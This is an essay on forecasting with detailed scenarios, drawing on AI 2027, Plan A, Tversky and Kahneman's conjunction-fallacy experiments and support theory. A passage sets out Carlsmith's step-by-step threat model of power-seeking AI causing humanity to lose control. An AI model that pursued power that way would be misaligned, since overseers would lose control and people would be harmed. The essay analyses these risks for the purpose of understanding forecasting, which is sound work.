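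While writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he also had the idea that if one company pulled ahead, its rivals would gain a reason to call for safety rules. His favourite example comes from a war game his team played while preparing *AI 2027*. Players asked whether very capable AI could build a reliable lie detector. If so, two rival governments could question each other's leaders every day about whether they were breaking a treaty. A president could also test the loyalty of his own staff, and in the game this led to a coup and a countercoup.

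A story with dates makes its author cover periods and subjects she has no ready opinion about. An essay about whether AI is dangerous might never discuss the personality of chatbots. Other people have found the extra detail useful too. The reviewer who wrote *Plan A by AI 2040* had already analysed a broadly similar scenario, but was still surprised by some of what the new one added.

But these are an enthusiast's memories of his best ideas. They don't show how many of his other ideas were wrong, or what he would have thought of if he had spent the same time on an ordinary essay. He guesses that *What 2026 Looks Like* took him two months of half-time work. Detailed scenarios also miss things. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that *Plan A* considers many possibilities but not that the government might take over the AI companies, which politicians would have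 strong motives to do.

### Something definite to dispute

Two people can each spend a couple of hours writing a dated scenario, then compare the two and find where they diverge. In Kokotajlo's example, two stories agree for three years, then one has an explosion in AI capabilities and the other a gradual transformation of the economy. A critic can also accept most of someone else's scenario and rewrite it from the step she rejects.

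*Plan A* attracted specific objections that nobody could have made to a general call for international cooperation. For example, it puts Chinese data centres in Canada, where the United States could easily destroy them if the deal broke down. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction Zvi Mowshowitz included in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters allowing thousands of these buildings, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target.

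Details help less when people disagree about a basic premise. Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, found *Plan A* so implausible that he was "not sure where to start". Readers may also argue about details that hardly matter. *AI 2027* has JD Vance winning the 2028 presidential election. Kokotajlo's team had to choose a winner, but he told Sun that they weren't confident Vance would even run. The AI Futures Project admits that it is awkward to write in a story that the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", so its doubts end up in footnotes and supplements.

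### One draw from many futures

Some defenders of detailed scenarios compare them to samples from a probability distribution. The author has many possible futures in mind, each with some probability, and the scenario is one drawn from them.

A single scenario can show things that an average hides. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a strike, and that a strike would close the port for eleven days. The average closure is 3.3 days, but in her forecast the port either closes for eleven days or stays open. A scenario about the strike also shows which events go together, such as the closure and the jammed lorry park up the coast, while a list of separate probabilities would not.

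But a reader learns little about the rest of the distribution from a single draw. Suppose he thinks the analyst's probability of a strike is equally likely to be 90 per cent or 30 per cent. The analyst draws one future at random, and it contains a strike. That result is three times as likely at 90 per cent as at 30, so he should now be 75 per cent confident in the higher figure, but he still doesn't know what her other futures look like.

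Authors rarely choose events at random. Those who write forward from the present tend to pick the most natural next event, which can produce a very unusual future. If ten unrelated surprises each have a 30 per cent chance of happening this year, an author who always chooses the likelier outcome will write a year without any of them, but the chance of such a year is less than 3 per cent. On average, three of the ten will happen. An author who chose outcomes at random, according to their probabilities, would usually include a few surprises, though probably not the ones that will actually happen.

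Kokotajlo calls *AI 2027* his team's best guess, but says the chance of exactly that story happening is extremely small. He wants people to write many more branches so that readers can see a tree of possible futures. *AI 2027* has two endings, and a contest for further scenarios brought in about fifteen entries, most of which he thought were poor. Two endings don't imply a 50 per cent chance of each, and readers couldn't infer probabilities even from a large collection unless its authors explained how they chose the stories.

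*Plan A* is drawn from a much narrower set of futures, those in which America acts wisely. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that its authors give something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if that happens. Friedman cites a range of 3 to 15 per cent for the individual authors, and Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate by the time he appeared on a Lawfare podcast. Readers can't get any of these numbers from the story.

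### Inquiry and advocacy

Kokotajlo writes scenarios to work out what he expects and to warn people about it. He says *AI 2027* wasn't written to prove a point. The events were his team's best guess at what would happen. The team collected comments from more than a hundred people, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team credits him with "the fun parts of the story".

Kokotajlo worries that AI companies will use the scenario to raise money or to justify cutting corners on safety, but he thinks they would find other excuses without it. He compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff, where it would be silly for the passengers to keep quiet for fear that the driver will speed up.

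The objection is that a writer who wants to persuade has reasons to change or omit events, and readers can't tell when this has happened. Alexander gives two examples from *Plan A*. The authors took the division of the galaxies out of the main text because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. The scenario also has AI capabilities explode soon after AIs take over some powers of government in 2040. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow", but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast.

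Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, calls *Plan A* an optimistic forecast. He complains that readers can't tell which parts the authors want and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz replies that any story has to balance hope and realism, and notes that Larsen pointed to a supplement that separates the two. That is a reasonable answer for people who read the supplement, but Mowshowitz also expects that most people who discuss *Plan A* won't read the scenario at all.

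A vivid story also doesn't necessarily persuade people of what its authors intended. Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. When an interviewer asked him about pausing AI, he worried that China would carry on. SE Gyges's response to *AI 2027* concludes that the scenario completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously. One answer can't establish that, since Vance may have had the same worry before he read the scenario.

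I don't think inquiry and advocacy are incompatible, but authors should decide what happens in a scenario before they think about the audience, and then tell readers what they changed for effect.

### Smooth stories and missing paths

A scenario writer can state in six words that "the two governments agree on inspections," whether or not such an agreement is possible. If she is skilled, her readers may miss any difficulty, and so may she.

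*Plan A* has at least one difficulty of this kind. Its AIs must be good enough at philosophy for humans to trust them with power. In the discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors agreed that this might be very hard and wished that the team, which had written about other things in great detail, had "written (and thought) about this more carefully". The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a scenario can make authors more confident while they are still confused about the parts they skipped, and it recommends outside reviewers.

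Failing to write a story is weak evidence too, because the author may lack imagination or know too little about the subject. Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose half of all proposals would work, and an author can write a plausible story for 80 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the rest. If she succeeds, the chance that the proposal works rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If she fails, it falls to 33 per cent. She learns more from failing than from succeeding, as the group suggests, but a third of the proposals she rejects would have worked.

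The evidence for all these benefits is still worked examples and testimony, including the scenario workshop's feedback survey. Researchers have measured how imagining an event affects its judged probability, and how scenario exercises affect forecasts and decisions, but those studies don't measure how many flaws writing uncovers. Researchers could test this without much difficulty by planting known flaws in a dozen policy proposals, asking some people to write scenarios and others to write ordinary critiques in the same number of hours, and comparing how many flaws each group finds.

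## Why a detailed story is less probable than it seems

The details that expose a weak plan also make a story less likely to come true. The retailer's analyst learned something by working out where the diverted ships would go, but her story now comes true only if they go there. Yet readers often find the longer story more believable.

### Multiplying the steps

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

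where P(B given A) is the probability of B in those futures where A happens. It can't be more than 1, so the product can't be more than P(A). That is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not one event causes the other.

The forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance to a strike that closes the port for at least a week. Suppose such a strike has a 60 per cent chance of being about the cranes. The chance that such a strike happens and is about the cranes is then 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 per cent. If the smaller harbour would jam in 70 per cent of those cases, the chance of all three falls to about 13 per cent.

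If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A reader would still find little to object to, because each step is likely given the earlier ones.

The probability of the whole story is also very sensitive to the probability of each step. The ten-step story has a 35 per cent chance if each step is 90 per cent likely, and a 60 per cent chance if each step is 95 per cent likely. Few people could explain why they chose 90 rather than 95.

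### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed that people often break the conjunction rule, which is that two things together cannot be more probable than either one alone. Their most famous problem describes Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 Canadian undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was also active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

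Training reduced the error only when the comparison was obvious. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight, doctoral students in decision science made the error about as often as undergraduates did. When social science graduates with several statistics courses rated the two statements directly, 36 per cent still made it. Doctors also made it when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91 per cent ranked the combination of an untypical and a typical symptom as more likely than the untypical symptom alone.

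Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability by how well a description fits, which they called representativeness. Feminism fits Linda, so adding it improves the match. When the researchers dropped the sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

In July 1982 they put forecasting questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and that suspension. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

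The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent and the second's was 0.47 per cent. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.) Adding an invasion more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it or left it unchanged. In a similar question, the estimate was 0.22 per cent for a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption alone and 0.36 per cent for the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

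The researchers also gave such questions to 245 students. Those asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people estimated its probability at 2.2 per cent, while those asked about an earthquake in California causing a flood that deadly estimated 3.1 per cent.

No participant saw both versions. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that people therefore can't have taken the shorter statement to mean a suspension without an invasion. But it also means that no forecaster gave contradictory estimates, and the results don't show which group was further from the truth. The group that saw the shorter statement may not have thought of Poland. If so, 0.14 per cent was too low, and the longer version helped by reminding people of a way relations could break down. Or 0.47 per cent may have been too high because the invasion made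 a good story. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment is about as consistent with scenarios improving forecasts as with scenarios distorting them.

### Why a cause makes the story feel likelier

Someone asked how likely it is that Poland will be invaded and relations broken off naturally pictures the invasion, then judges that relations probably wouldn't survive it. But that judgement estimates only the chance of a break if there is an invasion, and the question also requires the invasion to happen. If the invasion has a 1 per cent chance and would lead to a break 40 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 0.4 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the 40 per cent figure works as an anchor, pulling people's answers upwards even though they don't give it as their answer.

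They tested the effect of the link with a question about a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought it more likely that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. In another version, the heart attack and the age applied to two unrelated men. The separate probabilities were the same as before, but the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

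In a version that asked for percentages, the students who made the error estimated on average that 45 per cent of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A different group estimated what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and said 59 per cent. So the students who erred hadn't simply answered the second question instead, though their estimates may have shifted towards its answer.

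Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank the investigation's possible conclusions by likelihood. When one of these was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. In their other problems of this type, a motive tended to raise the estimate if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely and wasn't one people would readily think of themselves.

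That last condition may explain why the oil question produced a smaller effect, since anyone who imagines a collapse in consumption already thinks of high prices. The condition is a problem for scenario writers, because they hope to find plausible causes that nobody had thought of.

Stories also favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. Failure may be just as probable overall, but no single way of failing is likely enough to make a good story. For these reasons, Tversky and Kahneman accept scenarios as a way to stimulate the imagination or show that something could happen, but think them highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities.

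### Did people misunderstand the question?

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer thought that many people who failed the Linda problem had interpreted it sensibly. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or believable. The description of Linda would be irrelevant to a purely mathematical question, so participants assume that the experimenter wants them to use it.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, asked 18 Munich students to solve the problem and then explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility".

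They then described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers, and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. None of 20 students broke the rule, and in a second group only 3 of 23 did. When they instead asked for the probability that one of the 200 women, picked at random, was a bank teller, and the probability that she was both a bank teller and an active feminist, 16 of 24 students broke it. They concluded that the word "probability" caused many of the errors.

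Tversky and Kahneman had already found that asking "how many of the 100 participants" instead of "what percentage" cut errors on the heart attack question from 65 to 25 per cent. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. They had also left out the word "probable" and asked students to choose between hypothetical $10 bets. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" does, but 56 per cent still chose the second. That was well below the usual error rate for Linda, so both sides could claim some support from the result.

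The objection about "probable" seems weaker for the forecasters in Istanbul, who worked with forecasts professionally and had a scale marked in percentages.

The word "and" is also ambiguous. Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party will invite friends who aren't colleagues, too. People who read "bank tellers and feminists" this way, as everyone in either group, should give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig thought this explained some of Kahneman's results, and Kahneman disagreed, so they designed experiments together and had a third psychologist, Barbara Mellers, collect the data.

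Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, asked separate groups how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. One description used the clumsy but clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists". Hertwig expected the clearer wording to remove the error, while Kahneman expected the error to survive. Twenty years later Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test online with 1,032 people. These are the average estimates:

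| Experiment | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellers and colleagues, with one other category to judge | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with no other category | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Mellers and colleagues, with five other categories, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, with no other category | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

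Hertwig's prediction held in the second experiment but not in the first or third. Kahneman thought that people read a description more carefully when they judged it by itself, while other categories encouraged people to compare stereotypes. Hertwig replied that the extra categories in the third experiment had lowered the estimates for bank tellers, so a researcher could produce or remove the error by choosing which other categories to list. They published both interpretations.

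The 2021 replication used the conditions that had favoured Hertwig, and the error appeared with both wordings. But it disappeared when people were asked about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like James were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

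*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) proposes a rival explanation of the error, that people reason roughly according to probability theory but their memories add random noise. If a strike really has a 10 per cent chance and a strike plus a traffic jam has 9 per cent, fairly small random errors will often reverse the order. This explanation predicts more errors when one event makes the other very likely, as causes do. But random errors in both directions tend to cancel out in an average, so they don't obviously explain a threefold gap between two groups of forecasters.

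Another explanation, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* draws from later studies, is that people take a kind of weighted average of the parts' probabilities instead of multiplying them. Someone who gives Linda a 90 per cent chance of being a feminist and a 10 per cent chance of being a bank teller might then give her a 50 per cent chance of being both. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, because an average always falls between the numbers that go into it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner's chances of a fast second half-mile and of a mile under four minutes, 48 per cent thought the combination more likely than either part.

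The error is real but depends heavily on the content and wording of the question. None of these follow-up studies used the questions about Poland or the flood, so the evidence most similar to scenario writing is the least tested. Still, people do best when they can count cases and compare the short and long versions side by side. The reader of a scenario usually has only the long version and no cases to count.

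### Twenty versions of the strike

Defenders of scenarios reply that nobody has to believe every detail. Tversky and Kahneman themselves note that a forecast of 6 to 9 per cent inflation can be more useful than one of 3 to 12 per cent, although it is less likely to be right. Similarly, a detailed story is less probable than a vague one but shows how events might fit together, and a sensible reader then considers all the futures that resemble it.

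Suppose the analyst writes twenty versions of next year's strike. In one the dockworkers walk out in August over the cranes, in another they walk out in October over pay, and in a third the port stays shut for a month. She writes them so that no two could both come true, and gives each a 2 per cent chance. The probability that one of them happens is

20 × 0.02 = 0.40

Each version, including the August story, has only a 2 per cent chance of being right, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the retailer's goods will be stuck at sea. A critic may be right that the August story is unlikely, but that doesn't help the retailer decide whether to sell the warehouse.

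The same reply applies to *AI 2027*. Getting the winner of the 2028 election wrong would have little effect on the rest of the scenario. But if AI never speeds up AI research, most of the story would be wrong, and so would every other version of it.

But adding the probabilities works only if the versions exclude one another. If the port could have one strike in August and another in October, the analyst would count some futures twice. Small errors also add up, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes as a way to make almost anything look likely. Nobody can feel the difference between 1.5 and 2 per cent, but across twenty versions it changes the total from 30 per cent, which is the forecaster's figure, to 40 per cent.

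People also tend to assign the parts of an outcome a higher total probability than the whole, which is called subadditivity. The analyst should therefore also estimate the chance of any such strike directly. If she gets 30 per cent that way and 40 per cent by adding the parts, she has to revise at least one of her numbers.

She also has to decide which futures count as similar before she knows what happened. If the retailer has two weeks of stock, an eight-day strike and a month-long one have quite different consequences, so they probably don't belong together. If she decides afterwards, she can usually find some resemblance between her scenario and what happened.

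### The opposite error

People can misuse the conjunction rule by breaking an event into many steps, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying these to conclude that the event is very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy".

*The multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of a forecast by Nate Silver, the American election analyst. Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination in 2016 and gave each a 50 per cent chance, which multiplies out to less than 2 per cent. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got past the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of getting past the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 74 per cent, and he won the nomination.

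The first mistake in such an estimate is to judge the later steps by today's world. The right probability for each step is its chance in a world where all the earlier steps have happened, and that world may be very different. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that Silver judged the later stages by his original view of Trump, instead of asking what he would believe once Trump had won the earlier ones.

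The second is a reluctance to assign high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* estimates that the markets' 75 per cent in late March implied roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates, then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Both figures sound too high to someone who has read about overconfidence, but a forecaster who refuses to go that high can make anything look unlikely by adding steps. Arbital warns that knowing about the conjunction fallacy may make these arguments more persuasive.

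The third is to forget that an event can come about in other ways. Some of the "necessary" steps may not be necessary.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on AI that seeks power is the best-known case in the debate about AI risk. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step | Probability |
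|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
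| That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 per cent. Raising each of the first five figures by ten percentage points would make it 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would make it just under 2 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He did use conditional probabilities, so he avoided the crudest form of the mistake. But his critics worry that people rarely change their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. For example, someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly has a reason to think both that safe systems will be hard to build (the third step) and that unsafe ones could take over (the fifth). If the third step happens, that person should raise their estimate of the fifth.

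Treating related steps as independent can make a scenario seem much less likely than it is. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, he gives each of three steps towards disaster a 90 per cent chance, and if it is easy, he gives each 10 per cent. From today's view, each step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 per cent. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second now has an 82 per cent chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89 per cent chance. The correct answer is 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36 per cent, nearly three times as high.

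Carlsmith's 5 per cent figure also covers only one kind of disaster, and only up to 2070. It leaves out, for example, people who use AI to seize power for themselves. Limiting a report this way is reasonable, but a reader who treats 5 per cent as the total risk from AI ignores the other routes to disaster.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is still useful despite these problems. The formula is correct, and listing the steps lets readers see which number they disagree with. A forecaster who estimates the total probability directly may overlook a step that would have worried her.

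A forecaster can check an estimate by breaking the opposite outcome into steps too. A pessimist might say that humanity avoids disaster only if researchers learn to control AI, every leading developer uses their method, nobody steals a dangerous model, and governments prevent misuse. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety is 41 per cent, which makes disaster look more likely than not. A forecaster can therefore make either outcome look improbable by choosing to break that one into steps. Someone whose two chains give the same disaster a 5 per cent chance and a 59 per cent chance should work out why before believing either.

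### Separating claims from illustrations

An author can avoid much of this confusion by saying which parts of a story she is prepared to defend. The retailer's analyst might do it like this:

1. Before rereading her story, she estimates the chance of the bare outcome, a strike that closes the port for at least a week before the end of next year. This keeps the cranes and the lorry park from influencing the number.

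2. She goes through the story and asks of each detail whether she would admit to a mistake if it turned out differently. If so, it is a claim, and she words it so that nobody could argue afterwards about whether it happened. If not, it is an illustration, and she says what range of events it stands for.

3. She gives each claim a probability, assuming that the earlier claims have come true. For each one she pictures that world and asks what she would have learned by then.

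4. She multiplies the claims to get the probability of the whole group of similar futures. Then she estimates that probability directly, and changes her numbers if the two disagree.

Her notes might look like this:

| Detail in the story | Status | What she is saying |
|---|---|---|
| A strike closes the port for at least seven days | Claim | 30% |
| The cranes are the main issue | Claim | 60% if there is such a strike |
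| The smaller harbour's lorry park jams | Claim | 70% if both of the above happen |
| The strike begins on 9 August | Illustration | Any start after the contract expires |
| The port stays shut for eleven days | Illustration | One to three weeks is typical, but longer is possible |
| The employer postpones the cranes for two years | Illustration | Any settlement would do |

The three claims together have about a 13 per cent chance of being true, but the exact story is far less likely. If such a strike has a one in fifty chance of beginning on 9 August, and a one in ten chance of then lasting eleven days, the probability falls to about one in 4,000, even before accounting for the settlement.

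Finally, she lists the ways the port could close without a strike, such as a fire or a blocked channel. The retailer needs to know the chance that its goods will be stuck for any reason, which is higher than 30 per cent.

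## How imagining an outcome changes its judged probability

The analyst estimated the chance of a strike at the start of her notes, before rereading her own story. The order matters because, in experiments going back to the 1970s, people who had just imagined an event usually thought it more likely than other people did, although imagining it had given them no new facts. This is an obvious danger for a forecaster, but it may also be partly why scenarios are useful, because somebody who has never pictured a closed port probably underestimates the chance of one.

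### Ease as a clue

In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It works well most of the time, because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when examples come easily for some other reason. In ordinary English text, for example, K is more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, but most people think the opposite because words are easier to recall by their first letter.

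People can't rely on memory to judge the probability of an event that hasn't happened yet, such as a strike next year. Kahneman and Tversky suggested in 1982 that they instead imagine the situation and notice how easily it leads to the outcome. This is called the simulation heuristic. In one of their examples, two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. The first man's flight left on time, but the second man's left 25 minutes late, so he missed it by only five minutes. Nearly everyone expects the second man to be more upset, because it is easier to imagine him catching his flight.

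An analyst who has spent a week writing about an August walkout can picture it easily, partly from knowing about ports and partly from practice.

The feeling of ease itself seems to affect how common people judge something to be. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment in which 28 students recalled examples of something and estimated how common it was. Those who believed that an irrelevant feature of the setting was helping them remember gave the lowest estimates, and those who believed it was hindering them gave the highest. The experiment was very small, but it suggests that people discount ease when they can attribute it to something irrelevant. Readers of a scenario might do the same if they remembered that a skilled writer had made the events easy to follow.

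### Carter, Ford and an invented disease

In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues asked students to read about a psychiatric patient and explain why some later event, such as suicide or a run for political office, might have occurred. The students then judged the event more likely, even when they knew it was hypothetical. They may have done so because they had worked out causes for it, or just because they had pictured it.

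Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tried to separate the effect of imagining an outcome from that of explaining it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, he had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking some of the students to also explain the result they had imagined made no difference. According to OpenJDM's *The Availability Heuristic*, Carroll drew on the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that imagining a thing and seeing it involve similar mental processes, and that both affect what information a person takes in next.

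In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. This is odd, since teams earn invitations by winning. Perhaps the students could start from last year's record when predicting wins, but had nothing similar for invitations. If so, imagination has the most influence when base rates are missing, which is also when people tend to turn to scenarios.

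Imagining an outcome can make it seem less likely if the outcome is hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students were given familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles. Others were given symptoms that were harder to imagine, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the familiar ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who imagined having the harder ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

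So an author who struggles to write a story may conclude that its events are improbable, when she just doesn't know much about the subject. The retailer's analyst could write five stories about dockworkers' strikes in a morning. She would find it much harder to write one about a bankrupt shipping line, but her difficulty is little evidence of how likely shipping lines are to go bankrupt.

Imagining an outcome can also change what people do. In a study published in 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter described the advantages of cable television to some householders in Arizona and asked others to imagine enjoying those advantages themselves. About 20 per cent of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47 per cent of the second. This is a large effect outside the laboratory, but imagining may have made people want cable more rather than think any outcome more probable.

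Derek Koehler's review of this research, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes that people judge an outcome more likely after imagining it because imagining it requires treating it as a fact for a while. This explanation doesn't depend on how easy the outcome is to imagine. Someone who spends a few minutes imagining Carter winning notices the evidence that fits his victory, interprets unclear evidence as supporting it, and stops looking for other outcomes. When she goes back to estimating probabilities, she doesn't entirely give up that point of view.

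Koehler's explanation fits the disease experiment rather badly, because the students given the strange symptoms also had to assume that they had fallen ill, yet their estimates went down. Both processes may well affect judgment. If the problem comes from how easily people can imagine an outcome, a polished scenario does more harm than a clumsy one. But if Koehler is right, even a clumsy scenario shifts the estimate, and the remedy is to spend some time assuming that something else happened.

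### Vivid writing

The evidence that colourful scenarios mislead people more than dull ones is surprisingly poor. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson's 1982 review, *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, covered experiments that compared colourful with plain wording, text with and without photographs, and video with print. In most of them, the vivid version changed people's judgements no more than the dull one. Stories about individuals did tend to have more influence than statistics, but that may be because people make poor use of statistics.

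The Finnish food company Fazer asked a language model for a "more captivating" version of a future scenario, but the new version may not have made its managers much more likely to believe the scenario would happen.

This is compatible with Carroll's findings. Most of the experiments that Taylor and Thompson reviewed varied how a message was presented, while Carroll varied what people imagined. A reader can enjoy a colourful paragraph about pickets at the dock gates without working through how the talks would fail.

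Wording seems to matter when it leads people to think of specific cases. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder defendant whose DNA matched the evidence and who claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave his claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. Imagination may have improved their judgement here. If one person in a million would match by chance, a country the size of the United States would have more than 300 such people, and a juror who can't picture any of them may overlook them.

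Stories may influence people differently from vivid messages. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied how absorbed readers become in a story, which they called transportation. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs that better matched the story, for example about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. They also marked less when asked to point out anything in a story that seemed false.

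Most of this evidence is correlational, and people who already worried about psychiatric patients may have found the story more absorbing. But in one experiment Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that kept them from getting absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved less. Telling readers that a story was fiction generally didn't change how absorbed they were or what they believed afterwards, which suggests that a line saying "this is not a prediction" may not stop a scenario from influencing its readers. However, the experiments measured attitudes and general beliefs, and a story can make someone more worried about strikes without changing their careful estimate that a strike is 30 per cent likely.

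### Splitting an outcome into its parts

A scenario set usually does more than ask people to imagine one event. It takes a general outcome and breaks it into the specific ways in which it could come about, which psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Koehler proposed a formula for the effect of this in *Support Theory* (1994). They assume that people judge descriptions of events, rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If either A or B must happen, and not both, then the judged probability of A rather than B is

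P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a forecaster is asking whether a country will break up. The evidence she can think of for a break-up has a support of 1, and the evidence for the country staying together has a support of 4. She gives a break-up a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and staying together 0.8.

She then considers four ways the country could break up: a referendum, a constitutional crisis, an economic collapse and a revolt by one rich province. Each brings its own evidence to mind. If each has a support of 0.5, together they have 2, twice as much as "break-up" had when she thought of it as one thing. She judges each path separately against everything else and gives each a probability of 0.1. She hasn't thought any harder about the country staying together, so she still gives that 0.8.

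| Outcome | Before unpacking | After unpacking | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country breaks up | 0.20 | 0.40 (four paths at 0.10) | 0.33 |
| The country stays together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Her probabilities now add up to 1.2, when they should add up to 1. The usual fix is to divide each of them by the total. After that, the probability of a break-up is 0.33, up from 0.2 before the exercise. (The formula gives the same result, since 2/(2 + 4) is also 0.33.) Rescaling therefore makes the effect of the exercise harder to see but doesn't remove it.

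She could have unpacked the other outcome too. The separatists might split, the government might offer the provinces more money, or voters might lose interest. If this also doubled the support for staying together, from 4 to 8, the judged probability of a break-up would go back to 2/(2 + 8), or 0.2. It had risen because she wrote four stories about a break-up and none about staying together.

The forecaster's numbers don't show whether 0.2 or 0.33 is closer to the truth, but one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments can be checked against real figures. Stanford students estimated what share of American deaths had various causes. Some gave a single estimate for natural causes or for unnatural causes. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, or for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes.

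| Cause of death | Judged as one category | Sum of the judged parts | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 92% |
| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 8% |

Unpacking raised both estimates, which made the students more accurate about natural deaths and less accurate about unnatural ones. Describing unpacking only as a cure for narrow thinking, or only as a source of error, leaves out half of the results in this table.

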